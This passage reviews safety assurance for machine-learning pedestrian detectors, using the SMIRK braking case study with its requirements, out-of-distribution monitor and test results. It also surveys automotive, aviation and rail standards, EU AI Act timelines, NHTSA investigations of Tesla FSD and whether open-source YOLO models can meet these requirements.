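The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The system must therefore brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The table shows the main detector requirements derived from this rule and the results on the final test images. The first two rows give shares of all images, including a few without a pedestrian.

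| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position and process ten images a second. It easily met both requirements, with a maximum error of 12.8 cm and a maximum processing time of 52 milliseconds.

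These limits are the weakest part of the argument. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues adapted most of the others from earlier studies. They checked that the limits worked for SMIRK but didn't derive them from an acceptable rate of injuries.

### SMIRK's data and monitor

Under the data requirements, the images must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, they must show pedestrians 10 to 100 m away, from every angle and at every speed from standing to running. They must include women and children, and no labelled box may be more than 10% larger than the tightest possible one. The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones.

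The developers trained the detector on three adult figures. A separate company ran the final test with three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The test's more than 200,000 images of pedestrians therefore showed only three different people.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar content well, so a large error suggests that the input contains something unlike the training images. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, but the background's effect on the error masked the object's, so they switched to the contents of the bounding box. They also turned the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m, where it couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people. SMIRK permanently ignores any object the monitor has rejected.

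Without the monitor, the detector produced twice as many false positives as allowed, although the team had chosen its confidence cut-off of 0.448 to meet that limit on the development images. The monitor rejected all the simple shapes and brought the false-positive rate well below the limit. But it also rejected real pedestrians, increasing misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972.

Borg and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The requirement for five-frame sequences allows two or more misses in at most 1% of them. SMIRK with its monitor reached 2.3%, but the results table uses a limit of 3%.

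The extra misses were also concentrated on the construction worker, who appeared in 2,546 of the 2,762 pedestrian images the monitor wrongly rejected, always within 50 m. The three figures followed the same scripted scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 images at that range. The worker's miss rate is therefore roughly 9%, above the 7% limit, while the average for all three is well below it. Borg and colleagues checked this limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. SMIRK's domain explicitly includes road workers, and because a single rejection is permanent, the miss rate per image probably understates how often SMIRK would fail to brake for a worker.

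### Whole-system tests and later work

The whole system did better in simulated drives. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes, it never braked. The results held when the team repeated the scenarios with speeds and distances changed by up to 10%. But 50 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

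The two collisions counted as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. In one, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have hit her at about 6 m/s. The paper doesn't report the delay between the radar's warning and the braking, so the warning may have come late, or the brakes may have responded slowly. A test that measures only the detector's reaction would miss either problem.

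The simulator limits what these results can show about a real road. Its scenes contained only what the team added, so the detector never saw a bush, a signpost or a deer that it might mistake for a person. All pedestrians returned the same radar signal, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues say SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle, and they exclude deliberate attacks and people sitting or lying on the road.

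Later researchers have mostly reused SMIRK's data. *PCICF* (2025) found that the data didn't represent city junctions well enough, because each scene has only one pedestrian, and extended them to include groups of up to three. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning* (2024) used the data alongside real recordings to test a way of finding pedestrian crossings in video, but didn't test SMIRK's own detector on real roads. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) is more relevant to the construction worker. It designs the monitor of a YOLO-based braking system to minimise the whole system's risk, which penalises the monitor for wrongly rejecting a pedestrian. But this work was also done in a simulator, with artificial rain as the unfamiliar condition.

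A safety case also has to stay current. If SMIRK's developers retrained the detector on construction workers, most of the test evidence would be out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) points out that AMLAS doesn't discuss software support for updating the argument after such a change.

### What the car standards require

No single standard covers everything that can go wrong with a detector in a car.

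| Standard | Problem it addresses | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A flipped memory bit deletes a box |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without any fault | The detector works as built but misses a construction worker |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The training images contain no construction workers |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The argument assumes there are no roadworks on the route |

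ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can prevent the harm. A higher rating brings stricter rules for developing software and detecting hardware faults. For a detector, this means protecting its memory, processing time and weights file. A detector can meet these requirements and still miss a pedestrian, because poor training isn't a fault in the usual sense.

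ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), fills that gap. Engineers list the conditions that could make a working system dangerous, such as low sun or unusual clothing, and test the system in each. They also look for hazardous conditions not on the list and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet one. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system or restrict where it may operate. Borg and colleagues found that SOTIF and AMLAS work well together because SOTIF covers the whole system, while AMLAS covers the evidence for the learned part.

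ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to machine learning. It covers a model's requirements, data collection and checking, training, testing, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs.

UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, an independent assessment, and measurements in service that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. Like the other three, it doesn't set a minimum recall, so a claim that a detector "complies" means little unless the supplier also gives the limits it chose and the reasons for them.

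### Aviation and rail

Aviation is stricter, largely because an aircraft can't stop in the air. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for testing alone to demonstrate. Manufacturers therefore rely on redundancy and on a tightly controlled development process in which they trace every piece of software to a requirement. They can't do this for a detector's weights, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

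The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with guidance issued in stages. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the first usable version, which covered only systems that assist a human (Level 1). A second version in 2024 added systems that work in a team with a human, and in November 2025 EASA proposed more formal rules. The guidance replaces tracing each line of code with "learning assurance", which requires showing that the data cover the operational domain, that the model generalises beyond its training data, and that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the trained one. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE drafted a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that takes a similar approach. Both efforts began with models that stop learning before they enter service, as YOLO models normally do.

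A train can stop only over a long distance, and its detector must identify which track an obstacle is on. The German research project safe.trAIn, on driverless regional trains, therefore included a track detector that labels each pixel as track or not. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) used this detector to demonstrate a method similar to AMLAS, in which engineers list known weaknesses of machine learning, turn each into a checkable requirement, and collect evidence that the weakness is absent. The project also linked its argument to EN 50126, the main railway standard for reliability and safety. However, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes the safety of driverless trains on open lines as unsolved in general.

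Railways can set limits more easily because they can compare a new system with the one it replaces. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that autonomous trains must be at least as safe as today's. EU Regulation 402/2013 allows a simplified approval if a vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the human driver. But few people have measured how well drivers detect obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and their distances from the obstacle, at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and contrasts. A detector requirement based on such data is much better justified than SMIRK's 93%. It still leaves out the other things a driver does, such as noticing an odd noise or a person behaving strangely on a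 platform.

Rail engineers also rely on redundancy. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) calculates a low failure rate for a freight train system that combines several detection channels, assuming the channels are statistically independent. The camera and lidar results of Cao and colleagues are a reason to measure that independence.

### EU law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A detector can become high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the detector is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or is such a product itself, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act's original text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A detector that stops a robot when someone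 approaches is a safety component, but one that counts parcels usually isn't.

The second way is through the list of uses in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management of road traffic. A detector that closes a tunnel lane when it finds a stranded car could count as such a component.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the high-risk rules |
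| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products in Annex I |

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the Act's two high-risk dates through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but no such standard yet covers a detector's accuracy or training data.

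The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the amendment as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive, and that the EU has only gained more time. That time has some value for detector developers if the missing standards arrive before the new dates.

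The EU AI Act's high-risk rules require risk management, suitable and representative data, event logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but they set no numerical limits. They don't apply directly to cars, trains and drones. The Commission has to take them into account when it writes the rules for those vehicles, so a carmaker will mainly deal with vehicle approval law.

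The Machinery Regulation, which covers presses, robots and other machines, replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It isn't obvious whether this includes a YOLO model whose weights never change after training. If it doesn't, an outside assessment may still be required, because makers of devices that detect people near a machine can assess these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Whether an outside assessment is required also affects whether the detector is high-risk under the AI Act. A machine builder should settle this with an assessment body early, and check in the amended Annex I which duties come from the AI Act and which from machinery law.

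### US investigations

The United States doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards and can order a recall.

The main current investigation of camera perception by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes NHTSA as saying that the system "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras". NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

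The suspected defect is in the monitor rather than the detector. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can recognise when fog, glare or dust has degraded its view, and whether it alerts the driver in time. Tesla has updated this function, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. That is consistent with the weak results of published monitors in real bad weather, though Tesla's design isn't public.

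In a further letter, NHTSA asked Tesla about its design strategies, testing and timelines. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, dates the letter to 2 July and gives 12 August as the deadline. It says NHTSA also wants material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a recall or NHTSA closing the case.

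By contrast, Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its ghost-braking investigation in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The SMIRK team had rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to control. Both assessments can be right, because the SMIRK team rated the worst case and NHTSA reported what it found in practice. But a carmaker that sets its false-alarm limit from the worst case alone may accept too many missed detections to meet it.

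### Can an open-source detector meet the standards?

Supporters of open-source detectors can point to SMIRK, which used the YOLOv5 architecture without modification. Anyone can inspect the code and repeat the tests on a fixed version, which is harder with a supplier's proprietary model. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component without knowing the final vehicle, as long as the supplier states its assumptions and the carmaker checks them. In principle, someone could offer a YOLO model on those terms, with fixed weights, documented training data, a stated operating domain and measured miss rates.

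But SMIRK shows less than this, because Borg and colleagues reused only the architecture and the training software. They trained the weights from scratch on data they had specified and checked. The weights most people download were trained on COCO, whose makers chose its images without any particular vehicle, camera or hazard in mind. Nobody can show that those images meet requirements written after they were collected, and many of COCO's labels are missing. Even SMIRK's own detector met its false-positive limit only with the monitor.

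The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not when someone sells it or puts it into service as a high-risk system. The duties then fall mainly on the company that supplies the finished system, which can't pass them to the volunteers who published the code.

The surrounding system can't make up for every failure of the detector. SMIRK's monitor and rules can't recover a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 missed, and a second sensor may miss the same person. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the detector misses people, and evidence for each group of people and each condition in the system's domain. A downloaded model might meet that limit, but the company would have to show this in its own tests, on its own camera and chip, and explain why the gaps in the original training data don't matter for its use.
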